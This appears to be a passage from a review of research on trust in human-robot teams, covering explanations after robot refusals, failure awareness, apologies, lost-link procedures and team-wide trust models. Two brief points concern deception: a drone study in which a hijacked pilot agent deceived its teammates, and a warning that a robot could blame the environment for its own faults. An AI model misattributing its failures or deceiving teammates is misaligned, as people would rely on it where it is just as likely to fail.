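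The anticipation ratio is only a rough guide to such messages. Suppose that in ten quiet minutes team members send 12 pieces of information and request 8, a ratio of 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. Then the rover fails, and in the next ten minutes they send 20 and request 16. The ratio drops to 1.25, although they are sharing more than before. The ratio also doesn't record who sent what to whom, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular person's messages earned a particular teammate's trust.

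Bhatti (2021), in *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust*, looked at individual pairs instead. Bhatti used chat logs from 28 of the 30 drone teams to count messages in which one participant gave the other information without being explicitly asked, then compared the counts with the receiver's trust in the sender. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.17, and none was significant.

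In a regression that combined ratings from before and after the failures, photographers who had received more unrequested information from the navigator tended to trust the navigator more in the missions with failures. This link weakened as the number of messages grew. In the mission without failures, the link was slightly negative and not significant (p = .069).

The positive result is open to doubt. The regression seems to have treated 112 ratings as independent, although they came from only 28 teams. It also used a stepwise method, with software adding and removing variables to find the best fit, which can make chance patterns look convincing. Even if the correlation is real, the messages may not have caused the trust. Bhatti notes that the automation failures forced the two participants to work together more, which could have increased both messages and trust.

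The pilot's script included no messages of this kind. The thesis therefore concerns trust between two people during an agent's failures, and it cannot show whether a robot that anticipated its teammates' needs would keep more of their trust.

### How people talk about the agent

People's messages may contain signs of how much they trust an agent. Cohen, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied chat from the earlier drone experiment, in which 22 teams flew ten missions with a scripted pilot. Two observers marked messages that treated the pilot as a person, for example by calling it "he" or "she", asking what it felt or saying "please", and messages that treated it as an object, for example by calling it "it".

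Photographers trusted the pilot more than navigators did at the end of the first session, but photographers' trust fell significantly by the end of the second (p = .048), and the gap closed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that photographers adjusted their trust more because they had to negotiate with the pilot, while navigators mostly sent it information. Humanlike talk was also less common in the eighth and ninth missions than in the second, while talk of the pilot as an object increased.

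These are parallel trends, and Cohen and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They measured trust only twice, so they could not check whether trust changed with people's language from one mission to the next. The overall tests for changes in language were not significant. The declines come from comparing missions in pairs. Ten missions make 45 pairs for each kind of talk, so about two would probably fall below the .05 threshold by chance.

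Cohen and colleagues propose that an agent could monitor such language and offer an explanation or apology when people start to treat it more like a tool. But humanlike talk rose again in the tenth mission, when an attacker hijacked the pilot and it began deceiving its teammates. An agent that took humanlike talk as a sign of trust would have misread the situation when trust was least justified.

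### A robot that declines to help

After the rover search, the Bristol researchers tested what happens when a robot gives a reason for not coming. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people (14 in person and 24 online) each played a firefighting computer game with a simulated robot for about 20 minutes. They could put out half of the fires alone and needed the robot for the rest. A short training session covered the controls and what the robot could do.

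Halfway through the game, the robot declined to help with a shared fire. For 19 players, its message was just "I'm busy." The other 19 read, "I can't come to help you right now," because it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions the robot really was helping someone, but the player could not see this. The robot became available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

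Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. The fifth rating came at the refusal.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal (point 4) | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| At the refusal (point 5) | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end (point 9) | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Share of lost trust recovered | 51% | 98% |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, so the explanation did not prevent the drop, but it did help trust recover. By the end, players who had read the explanation trusted the robot significantly more than those who had not (p = .026), and their average trust was almost back to its level before the refusal.

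The researchers suggest that players first reacted emotionally to being turned down and only later took in the reason. The robot's return may also have mattered, because it let players check the explanation. The explanation had implied that the robot would come once it had finished helping someone else, so its return was some evidence that this was true. Players who had read only "I'm busy" also saw the robot return, but they had been given no reason to expect it.

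The two messages differed in tone as well as in the reason. "I'm busy" is curt, and some players may have minded the rudeness. Giving a third group a polite refusal of the same length, but with no reason, would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of politeness.

A longer questionnaire, which players answered before and after the game, shows a much smaller difference. On a 100-point scale, trust fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 in the explanation group. Falls this similar are poor evidence of a difference between the groups, though the researchers took them as a sign that the explanation helped, because the first was significant (p = .047) and the second was not (p = .090). On two added questions, about whether the robot had integrity and acted as part of the team, ratings rose in the explanation group and fell in the other. The main evidence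 for recovery is the single question that players answered during the game.

The study measured trust over time, but not whether the player and the robot shared a mental model. The pairs were ad hoc, and the robot had refused a request rather than malfunctioned. Explaining a refusal can show that it was sensible, but an equally clear explanation of a broken gripper may give people a good reason to keep their trust low. Players had to use the robot for some fires, so the study cannot show whether those who had lost trust would otherwise have stopped calling it.

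### Explaining an error and explaining a choice

People may accept an explanation for a mistake more easily than one for a decision. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) simulated a military mission on a computer, in which a virtual human or a robot led the way and warned of danger. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

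Explaining the error restored people's ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining the choice restored only their ratings of ability. The results did not differ between human and robot partners.

In the firefighting game, an explanation for a choice went with higher ratings of integrity, but the reasons given were very different. The robot in that game left its teammate waiting so that it could rescue someone, while the partner here exposed its teammate to danger to save time. An explanation reveals a robot's priorities, and people who disagree with them may reasonably trust its intentions less.

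The explanation that protects trust best may also be misleading. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot did not follow a person's directions and then gave one of several reasons. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust most, and admitting a lapse of integrity repaired it least. A designer who cared only about restoring trust might therefore have a robot blame the environment for its own faults. If a rover blames concrete walls for a failure caused by a loose connector, the team will go on trusting it in open spaces, where it is just as likely to fail.

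*Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, compared apology, denial and compensation after a robot had shown a lack of either competence or integrity. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two responses after both kinds of violation.

### Robots that notice their own failures

A robot can explain only a failure that it has detected. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested how much this matters with a real one-armed robot and 54 people who had never worked with robots. Each person completed six Tangram puzzles with the robot, taking turns to place large plastic pieces on a printed outline. An experimenter monitored and controlled the robot from the next room, though it made most of its movements by itself.

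The robot failed on purpose in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It might freeze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged, or fail to close its gripper and carry on as if it were holding something. Each participant saw it respond in three ways over the session:

- With no awareness, it continued as if nothing had happened.
- With partial awareness, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong, and asked the person to make any necessary fixes.
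- With full awareness, it named the mistake and apologised. If it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, it also corrected the error.

After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot significantly more if it showed partial or full awareness than if it showed none. Trust did not differ significantly between partial and full awareness. After the robot froze, none of the responses made a significant difference to trust. Many participants saw the pause as harmless, and one called it "processing time". An apology for something people have barely noticed may only draw attention to it.

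The comments suggest why silence was harmful. One person felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Another saw a piece in the wrong place and began to doubt their own reading of the puzzle, so the robot's silence damaged this person's understanding of the task as well as of the robot. With partial awareness, some people were glad to be asked for help, while others thought the robot should have fixed its own mistake.

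The experiment does not isolate the effect of awareness, because an aware robot also apologised and a fully aware one usually repaired the error too. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that the robot might make minor errors and could detect some of them. People without this warning might have reacted more strongly.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also compared people who saw the same failure three times with people who saw three different ones. If a robot always fails in the same way, people can blame one faulty part and go on trusting the rest, as the searcher who knew about smoke did. According to the paper's abstract, trust fell less when the failure repeated, but the difference was not significant (p = .36). After the second failure, people rated the robot as less intelligent if the failure was of a new kind than if it repeated the first, but this difference had disappeared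 by the third failure. Only 18 people saw repeated failures, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

On a seven-point scale, average trust was 6.66 after the faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. The researchers did not ask about trust after the third and fifth puzzles, which the robot also completed without failing, so the ratings show trust just after each failure but not how far it recovered in between.

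### How much apologies and explanations achieve

Studies of trust repair are hard to compare because an "apology" can contain many different things. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that it will not happen again, and a request for forgiveness. If a robot says that its gripper did not close, its teammates learn what to watch for, but "sorry" alone does not help them predict when it will next fail.

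A promise to improve can raise trust, but it is particularly risky if the robot fails again. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and others in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. They also cite *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues. In that study, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A promise raises expectations, so a second failure comes as a bigger surprise. A robot should therefore promise to improve only if something about it has changed.

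The most useful overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, which combined 22 experiments with 3,763 participants, all comparing an attempt to repair trust with no attempt. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small, which Esterwood described as "So small that it's not practically meaningful."

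That is a reason for caution about the firefighting game, where the explanation group finished 1.68 points higher on a ten-point scale. With 19 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller than the observed one. But an average over many kinds of failure can hide situations in which a message helps a lot. A refusal with a good reason may be one of them, because people lack information that one sentence can supply.

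Repeated failures seem to reduce the benefit. In an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert, which the World Economic Forum (2023) describes, no repair strategy fully restored people's view of a robot as trustworthy after three mistakes. *When Robots Say No* points out that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to return. People may also simply have learned that the robot was unreliable, in which case their lower trust was better calibrated than full recovery would have been.

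Repaired trust may not last, either. Naderi and colleagues had a four-legged robot apologise after it failed to deliver bricks, then asked participants about trust again after a short period of reflection. Those aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust that the apology had restored, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. The study had only 30 participants, so the age difference needs testing with more people.

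Some evidence from outside simulations suggests that speaking up about mistakes helps protect trust. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant based on a large language model. People trusted the assistant more when it communicated its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust, and communicating them early tended to work better. However, the assistant had no body, and the people did all the building.

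### Moving together

People who work side by side adjust to each other's pace without discussing it. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) looks for this coordination in the Bristol search. Ultrasound trackers on the rovers and each participant's hard hat recorded their movements. The analysis covers 20 of the 22 searches, ten with the communications outage and ten without.

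Webb and colleagues used cross-approximate entropy to measure synchrony whenever a rover was within two metres of the person. Roughly, a computer takes a short stretch of the person's speed, finds similar stretches in the rover's speed, and checks how often the two are still similar a moment later. The less often they are, the higher the entropy and the weaker the synchrony. For the outage group, the researchers compared synchrony in the first three minutes with synchrony after the link came back.

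People whose movements became less synchronised with the blue rover tended to lose more trust (r = −0.65, p = .04). For the red rover, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.42, p = .23). In the group without an outage, neither rover's correlation was significant.

With ten people, a correlation of −0.65 is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.91 to −0.03, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. It was also the only one of four correlations to reach significance. The link may have been clearer for the blue rover because people spent more time near it. This was largely an accident of the set-up, since the demonstration had led most people to start in the direction the blue rover was going. The trust questionnaire had no separate questions for each rover, so we can't tell whether people lost trust in the blue one in particular.

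The direction of cause is also unclear. Lower trust may have made people warier around the rovers, so they moved less fluently. Or spending three minutes apart may have disrupted the coordination between person and rovers, regardless of trust. The measurements also partly reflect how the experimenters driving the rovers responded to the participant.

Even if larger studies confirm the link, movement could warn of falling trust only while people and robots were close together, and search teams often spread out. It also would not show why trust had fallen or whether the fall was justified.

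Besides moving, a robot can signal without words through lights or sounds, which Webb and colleagues suggest could make its state easier to read. In Bristol, a light that came on when the rover lost its link could have shown a person standing beside it that it was not receiving calls, even while the tablet could not reach it.

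## Do agreed procedures for failure protect trust?

A warning light on the Bristol rovers would have helped only participants who knew what it meant and what to do next. Team members can get that knowledge from a collaboration protocol, a procedure they agree in advance for who does what, who tells whom and what happens when something fails. Researchers have tested parts of such protocols with simulated robots and unmanned aircraft, but few measured trust.

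### What a failure protocol contains

Drone crews have written procedures for a "lost link", when the operator can no longer control the aircraft. CAP Drone Wiki's *Lost Link* tells operators to first confirm that the controller shows a lost link. They then say "Lost Link" aloud to the crew and anyone nearby, try the return-to-home function, and expect the drone to start its programmed behaviour. They look for causes, such as a badly pointed antenna, only after these steps.

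The aircraft needs instructions too. According to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a page on a flight-training site, these should cover at least its route, its altitudes, where it will circle, how people will communicate, and where to end the flight deliberately if nobody can recover the aircraft. Some aircraft also switch their transponder to code 7400, which signals to air traffic controllers that the link is lost. Older systems may send 7600, the general code for radio failure, so controllers cannot tell from the code alone which problem the aircraft has.

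A protocol for a search robot would need similar parts:

- a test for deciding that the robot has failed
- a person who announces the failure, and fixed words for doing so
- someone to take over the robot's task, or a rule for postponing it
- a safe behaviour for the robot in the meantime
- a check that the robot must pass before it returns to work

In *Validation of UAS Contingency En Route HITL Simulation*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) studied how long controllers need to respond when an unmanned aircraft loses its link. They suggest telling controllers within two minutes, and having the aircraft wait at least four minutes after controllers receive its route before turning.

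Knowing the procedure may matter more than what the procedure is. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures*, describe earlier discussions in which controllers cared more about knowing an aircraft's lost-link procedure than about its content. In their own simulation, ten controllers worked with lost-link routes written in the same format as ordinary flight procedures and rated them effective.

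### Three minutes without a link

Suppose a searcher, a medic and a rover are checking a building when the rover's transmitter overheats and cuts the link for three minutes. In one version, the team has no procedure for a lost link. In the other, the rover and the searcher's tablet exchange a short signal every second, and both treat the link as lost after ten seconds without one.

| Time | No procedure | With a procedure |
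|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | The searcher calls the rover and gets no answer | The tablet shows "link lost" and a light on the rover turns amber |
| 0:20 | She calls again | She radios "Lost link, rover two, room five", and the medic repeats it |
| 1:00 | She keeps calling and wonders if the rover is ignoring her | The medic takes over room five, and the rover drives back to the last place where it had a signal |
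| 2:00 | She leaves her own room to look for the rover | She carries on searching |
| 3:00 | The rover answers, but nobody knows whether it finished room five | The rover reports how far it got in room five |
| 3:30 | She hesitates to use it | It passes a test command, and she radios "Rover two back" |

Agreed procedures are predicted to make trust drop less and recover faster after a failure. Guo and Yang's model, in which trust is α ÷ (α + β), shows one way this could happen. Suppose the searcher starts at Beta(9, 1), or 0.90, and each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. Without a procedure, she makes six calls and counts each unanswered one as a failure, so her trust falls to 9/16, or 0.56, and she would need 19 successes to get back to 0.80. With a procedure, she stops calling and counts one failure, so her trust falls to 9/11, or 0.82. These numbers are invented, and the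 prediction depends on people counting failures in this way.

A procedure could also make matters worse if it fails. If the rover stays where it is instead of driving back, the team has seen both the link and the fallback fail. *UAS Contingency Management* (Fern, Rorie and Shively) mentions a real case from 2010, when a Fire Scout drone's lost-link procedure did not go as its crew expected and the drone flew into restricted airspace around Washington.

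A procedure also should not keep trust high whatever happens. If the transmitter overheats every twenty minutes, the team may handle each outage so smoothly that nobody notices how unreliable the rover has become. The protocol could require someone to log every outage and take the rover out of service after the third.

### Writing the agreement down

De Visser and colleagues base part of their theory of long-term trust on "work agreements" between people and robots. In de Visser and colleagues' notation, an agreement has four parts:

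⟨debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent⟩.

Once the antecedent is true, the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the consequent. In the example, after ten seconds of silence (antecedent), the rover (debtor) owes it to the searcher (creditor) to drive back to the last place with a signal (consequent). Under another agreement, the searcher could owe the medic a radio message.

Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, added two concepts, the agreement's lifespan and its acceptance. They built the scheme into software for disaster-response robots so that the system could activate agreements and monitor whether the parties kept them. They report that a robot adapted to its team as they had hoped, but they give no result for trust.

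Explicit agreements might help people judge a failure more precisely. If the radio link fails and the rover drives back as agreed, the searcher has reason to doubt the radio but not the rover's decisions. If the rover drives somewhere else instead, she has reason to doubt both. The Bristol participants had no agreed behaviour to compare with what they saw.

Designers can write a team design pattern for recurring situations, which is a reusable description of how people and machines divide a kind of work. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* describes three patterns for a first responder, a team leader and an artificial agent who must deal with dangerous changes in the weather. The agreements in these patterns set whom to involve, what type of notification to send and whether a robot should take over the person's task. For example, a team could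 have the agent alert the leader to a storm immediately but wait to alert the first responder until the danger is close.

De Visser and colleagues predict that partners with little goodwill between them will write more formal agreements, while partners with plenty will rely on informal ones. If they are right, procedures will appear to go with low trust in comparisons of existing teams, even if the procedures help. To test whether procedures help, experimenters would need to assign them to teams at random.

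### Who relies on whom for what

Matthew Johnson (not the Johnson who ran the drone-team experiments) and Jeffrey Bradshaw argue in *The Role of Interdependence in Trust* (2021) that designers should manage trust through interdependence, by working out who relies on whom for each part of the job and what support people need to rely on one another safely. In their view, it makes little sense to ask how much someone trusts a robot in general.

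Their earlier work with colleagues on "coactive design" turns this into a method. Designers list the subtasks and record which members can do each one alone, which can do it with help and which can only assist. They then ask whether teammates can see what the member doing the subtask is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it if necessary.

Applied to the search, the method shows where a lost link matters most. Either the medic or the rover can check an ordinary room, so the medic can take over there if the link fails. But only the rover fits under a collapsed floor, so an outage there stops the work. The team might therefore run a cable to the rover before sending it under the floor, and use the ordinary radio elsewhere.

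This approach reduces what people stand to lose, whereas an apology is meant to change what they think of the robot. One could object that it avoids the need for trust instead of protecting it. Trust requires vulnerability under Lee and See's definition, and a searcher with a perfect backup is hardly vulnerable to the rover. That may be a good outcome for a team in a damaged building, but researchers can't conclude that the team's trust is stable just because it keeps using the rover.

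### Who should take over?

Who takes over from a failed robot can also affect trust. *Flailing, Hailing, Prevailing* (Reig, Carter and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods for a group of robots to recover after one failed. The failed robot could fix its own error and carry on, transfer its intelligence to another body, or call a second robot to replace it. In the fourth method, a second robot noticed the failure and stepped in unasked.

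In one experiment, people trusted the system more, and thought it more competent, when a robot recovered by itself than when a second robot took over. A robot that fixes its own error shows people that it can cope, which they can't learn from watching a replacement. The experiment is among the few to vary the recovery procedure and measure trust, but it did not test a person taking over, which is the most likely fallback in a search team.

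Designers can compare takeover rules in simulation before they try them on people. In *Modelling and evaluating failures in human-robot teaming using simulation*, Ma, Ijtsma and colleagues (2018) extended a program called Work Models that Compute to spacewalks in which robots fail. The program represents the work, the interruptions a failure causes and the extra tasks needed to resolve it. Ma and colleagues used it to examine how differently configured teams respond when a robot fails to complete a task correctly.

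A simulation of this kind can show that a rule overloads one astronaut, but it does not model trust, so it cannot show whether that astronaut would use the robot again.

### Giving the person more authority

Another possible rule is that a robot loses some of its freedom to act after a failure. In the master's thesis *Put Words into Action*, Kroon (2025) tested a version of this rule with 30 people, each of whom led two simulated robots in a search-and-rescue game. RescueBot explored alone, HelperBot followed orders, and the person decided when HelperBot could assist RescueBot. About four minutes in, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist without asking the person.

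RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also gave up authority. It began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and these participants got a button that stopped it from requesting HelperBot.

| Average trust score | Promise only | Promise and less authority |
|---|---|---|
| Before RescueBot overrode the person | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| Just afterwards | 60.2 | 61.7 |
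| At the end | 58.8 | 55.1 |

Neither response restored trust on average, and the groups did not differ significantly in recovery (p = .147). Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it. Kroon suggests that the button reminded people of the violation and gave them more to do. The workload part of this explanation fits the data poorly, because people in that group who reported a higher workload tended to recover more trust (ρ = 0.56).

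A technical problem may have hidden any benefit. As the simulation ran, the time per step grew from about a tenth of a second to more than a second, and several participants complained about slow robots. Trust at the end may partly reflect this slowdown. Some participants also seem not to have minded being overridden, and one reported having made all the decisions the robots acted on.

The thesis is weak evidence against agreed procedures in any case. RescueBot's failure was a breach of the person's authority rather than a breakdown such as a lost link. RescueBot also offered the new rule only after the breach, so participants could not learn it beforehand or see it work as planned.

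### Returning to work

A protocol that ends with a test run has somewhat better support. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. Some saw a failure first, and everyone later saw the robot succeed.

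The successes restored the robot's perceived reliability, although it never apologised or explained. A success had the same effect whether or not it came straight after a failure. A short test in a safe room might therefore win back some trust before the team has to depend on the robot again. However, people watching a video have less to lose than searchers, and one test could miss a fault like the loose connector.

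Test runs may matter most to people who were sceptical from the start. In the brick-laying experiment, Naderi and colleagues found that pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct itself than about its sad face and apology. They recommend that a robot automatically ask for human confirmation or switch to a safer fallback after repeated errors, but did not test this rule.

### Checklists and crew training in human teams

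Hospitals and airlines have used agreed procedures for much longer than robot teams have, and the evidence on errors is far stronger there. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world. The team pauses at set moments to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

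Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared death rates at 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after they adopted checklists. The rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a significant change. Because the study compared each hospital with itself, other changes may have contributed to this result. A checklist may do little if staff tick the boxes without talking to one another.

Arriaga and colleagues (2013) ran a trial that more closely resembled a robot failure. Seventeen operating-room teams handled 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, half with a crisis checklist and half from memory. They missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklist and 23% without it.

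In aviation, crew resource management teaches crews to share information, question decisions and divide up work. O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations of this training and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. An effect on accidents is much harder to show because accidents are so rare.

None of these results measures trust in a teammate who has just failed. At the eight hospitals with the surgical checklist, staff ratings of teamwork and safety rose slightly, from 3.91 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. In the emergency trial, 97% of participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient, which shows confidence in the checklist but not necessarily in the colleagues using it.

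Procedures might build trust indirectly, by making helpful behaviour routine. *High-performing trauma teams*, a study of team leaders in emergency medicine, treats four behaviours as signs of a shared mental model: offering information unasked, offering help unasked, making suggestions and updating the team. A protocol can require updates, but a leader who gives them only because they are required may not share the team's understanding of the situation.

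### When the procedure does not fit

Procedures cover only the failures that somebody foresaw. For example, a procedure that sends the rover back to the last place with a signal may bury it if the ceiling has collapsed behind it. IJtsma argues in *Computational simulation of adaptation of work strategies in human-robot teams* that designers should build in flexibility from the start, because teams in complex settings such as space have to change how they work as conditions change.

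A fixed rule can cause a new failure, as it did in Kroon's study. The robots were programmed to wait for the person's answer before acting on certain finds, so when participants missed a message in the crowded chat or pressed the wrong button, the robots stood and waited. One participant felt that "control could be taken from me at any time", partly because the robot might stop asking questions. A time limit, after which the robot repeated its message or moved on to another room, would have prevented many of these delays.

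Defenders of procedures reply that routine steps free people to attend to anything unusual. A searcher who does not have to decide whom to tell about the lost link has more time to notice the collapsed ceiling. The experiment by Fern and colleagues is consistent with this. Twelve retired air traffic controllers managed a busy simulated sector with one unmanned aircraft in it. In some runs the aircraft lost its link and either turned back after one or eight minutes or kept to its planned course. In others it made an emergency landing, or nothing went wrong.

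The controllers knew in general terms what such aircraft do when they lose their link, but not that one would lose its link during the experiment. Their average workload on a seven-point scale ranged only from 3.64, when the aircraft turned back after eight minutes, to 4.02, when nothing went wrong. They let aircraft get too close to each other an average of 0.60 times per run, and this did not differ significantly between scenarios.

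Fern and colleagues did not measure trust. They also could not compare failures with and without a procedure, because the aircraft followed one in every run that included a failure. The twelve controllers had about 25 years of experience on average, and with so few of them the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The drone-team experiment gives the critics some support, since teams trained in prompt routine communication did no better than others when they had to find new routes for information. However, that training did not include a fallback procedure, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether one would have got in the way. A sensible compromise is to agree a procedure for the first minute after a failure, when people most need to know what has happened and who is acting, and leave later decisions to the team. Thompson and colleagues similarly recommended letting each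 airport adapt its lost-link procedures to local conditions but then keeping them consistent, so that controllers know which manoeuvre to expect.

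## How does one robot's failure affect trust across the whole team?

Every member of a search team may know the procedure for a rover failure, but they may still form different opinions of the rover afterwards. Suppose the searcher was standing next to the rover when it stopped, the medic heard about it over the radio, and the commander outside read one line in a log. Each will decide separately whether to use the rover again, and each may also think better or worse of the others.

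When one person works with one robot, trust in the partner is much the same as trust in the partnership. Prada, Homan and van Kleef (2024), in *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams*, argue that the two differ in larger teams. Trust in a team also depends on how it divides tasks, makes decisions and chooses leaders, and on how strongly its members identify with it. A medic can doubt the rover and still trust the team, because he expects somebody to notice when it stops.

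A team of two people and a rover involves trust in the robot, trust between the people, and trust in the team as a unit, called team trust. To measure all of it, a researcher would have to ask each person to rate their trust in every other member and in the team. With *n* people and *m* robots, the researcher would need *n*(*n* + *m*) ratings for each measurement, which is six for this team and 35 for a team of five people and two rovers.

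Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) offer a framework that covers all these relationships in *Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming*. They call trust "distributed" because it is spread over everyone with a stake in the robot, and "dynamic" because it changes over time. In their account, trust between people and trust in machines influence each other. After a rover failure, for example, the medic might trust the searcher's judgement less if she had recommended the rover, or more if she had warned him about it.

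*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) explains that researchers can map such a network by identifying the context and the stakeholders, then defining and measuring the trust between them. Few have done so with a working team. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) notes a lack of studies of teams with more than two members.

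### How one person's report changes another's trust

People who have not seen a robot fail can still lose trust in it. The National Academies point out that trust in a technology depends partly on its reputation, and therefore on what people tell one another about it, including gossip. Guo and Yang's Beta model, in which trust is α ÷ (α + β), covers only what a person sees for herself. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extended the model to include what she hears from a teammate.

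Suppose the medic tells the searcher how much he trusts the rover. If his figure is lower than hers, β grows by

*w* × (her trust in the medic) × (her trust in the rover − his trust in the rover),

where *w* is the weight she gives to bad reports. If his figure is higher, α grows in the same way, with a separate weight. A report that matches her own opinion changes nothing, and neither does one from somebody she does not trust at all.

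In this invented example, the searcher starts at Beta(9, 1) and gives a weight of 5 both to bad reports and to failures she sees herself.

| What the searcher learns | Her trust in the rover |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| A medic she trusts at 0.20 reports 0.40 | 9/10.5 = 0.86 |
| A medic she trusts at 0.80 reports 0.40 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| The trusted medic and then an equally trusted commander report 0.40 | 9/13.4 = 0.67 |
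| She sees the rover fail herself, with no reports | 9/15 = 0.60 |

Even if the commander heard about the failure only from the medic, his report still lowers her trust further, because the model does not record that both reports concern the same event. Real people may make this mistake too, so one failure could reduce trust in a robot more in a talkative team than in a quiet one.

The model also assumes that people pass on trust as a single number. If the medic says only that he no longer trusts the rover, the searcher has to trust it less in all conditions, but if he says that its camera failed in smoke, she can still trust it in clear air. A procedure that required people to report what happened, not just their verdict, might therefore limit the spread of distrust, but the experiment did not test this.

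Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people look for threats in images with the help of two simulated drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with a randomly assigned drone. Afterwards, participants rated their own drone and sent the rating to their partner. Then they rated their partner and the drone their partner had used.

The extended model fitted people's ratings better than one that ignored the partner's reports. Its typical error was 0.057 for the good drone and 0.082 for the poor one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for the simpler model. Some improvement was to be expected, because the extended model has two more adjustable numbers for each person and drone, and Guo and colleagues measured its error on the same ratings they had used to fit it. They also asked people for a new rating right after they received a report, which encouraged people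 to react to it.

Another experiment with two drones and 15 sessions compared pairs of friends with pairs of strangers, 64 people in all. Trust in the drones spread between partners in both groups. Friends did not influence each other significantly more than strangers did, although they trusted each other much more and the model would therefore predict more influence. Perhaps people trust a friend in general without thinking the friend is a better judge of drones.

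### Two people and a robot navigator

A 2024 experiment measured trust in the robot, in the human partner and in the team. The partners in each of the 23 pairs first got to know each other through a practice task. Each pair then searched a burning virtual building with a robot navigator, which a hidden experimenter controlled. One participant was the mission specialist and the other the safety officer. They had to find and log victims while monitoring noxious fumes, and they could ask the robot for directions based on its heat sensors.

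Every pair completed five three-minute trials with a reliable robot and five with an unreliable one. The unreliable robot failed twice in its five trials. When it failed, it stopped against a wall, kept suggesting the same direction, or announced "system malfunction" and stopped.

| Outcome | With the unreliable robot |
|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | Lower (p < .001) |
| Trust in the team | Lower (p = .019) |
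| Trust between the two people | No significant difference (p = .123) |
| Distance covered | Greater (p < .001) |
| Victims found | More (p < .001) |
| Efficiency of the route | No significant difference (p = .056) |
| Fatigue | Higher (p = .003) |
| Mental workload | No significant difference (p = .249) |

The robot's failures damaged trust in the team, but the study detected no loss of trust between the people. With 23 pairs, it could have missed a small effect. It compared one condition with the other, so it also does not show how quickly trust in the robot returned after each failure.

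People found more victims with the worse robot. The researchers explain that teams often paused to talk to the navigator, and that when its directions were no help, the two people covered more ground themselves. If so, consulting even the reliable robot may have taken more time than it saved. In that case, relying less on the robot was a good decision, although it left people more tired.

The researchers also recorded both people's brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface. They calculated how closely the two people's signals rose and fell together, which is called inter-brain synchrony. With the unreliable robot, synchrony was lower in the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in understanding what other people believe and intend. The researchers take this as a sign that the pairs had changed how they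 worked together.

Researchers cannot yet measure synchrony instead of asking people about trust. In an earlier experiment by Yadav and others, synchrony in the same region was higher when a robot replaced the third human member of a team, even though people trusted the robot and the team less. In the later experiment, low trust went with low synchrony.

Failures may increase trust among the human members of a team. In one study, two participants worked with an AI teammate played by an experimenter. Under degraded conditions, trust between the two people rose, while trust between people and the AI fell. The people also sent each other more information without being asked.

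### A breakdown that left team trust intact

Trust in a team does not always fall when trust in its robot falls. In a 2022 experiment in the computer game Minecraft, people worked in 22 teams of three. Two members each operated a simulated robotic combat vehicle, and the third coordinated the mission. Hidden experimenters performed the vehicles' autonomous functions, such as spotting possible enemy soldiers.

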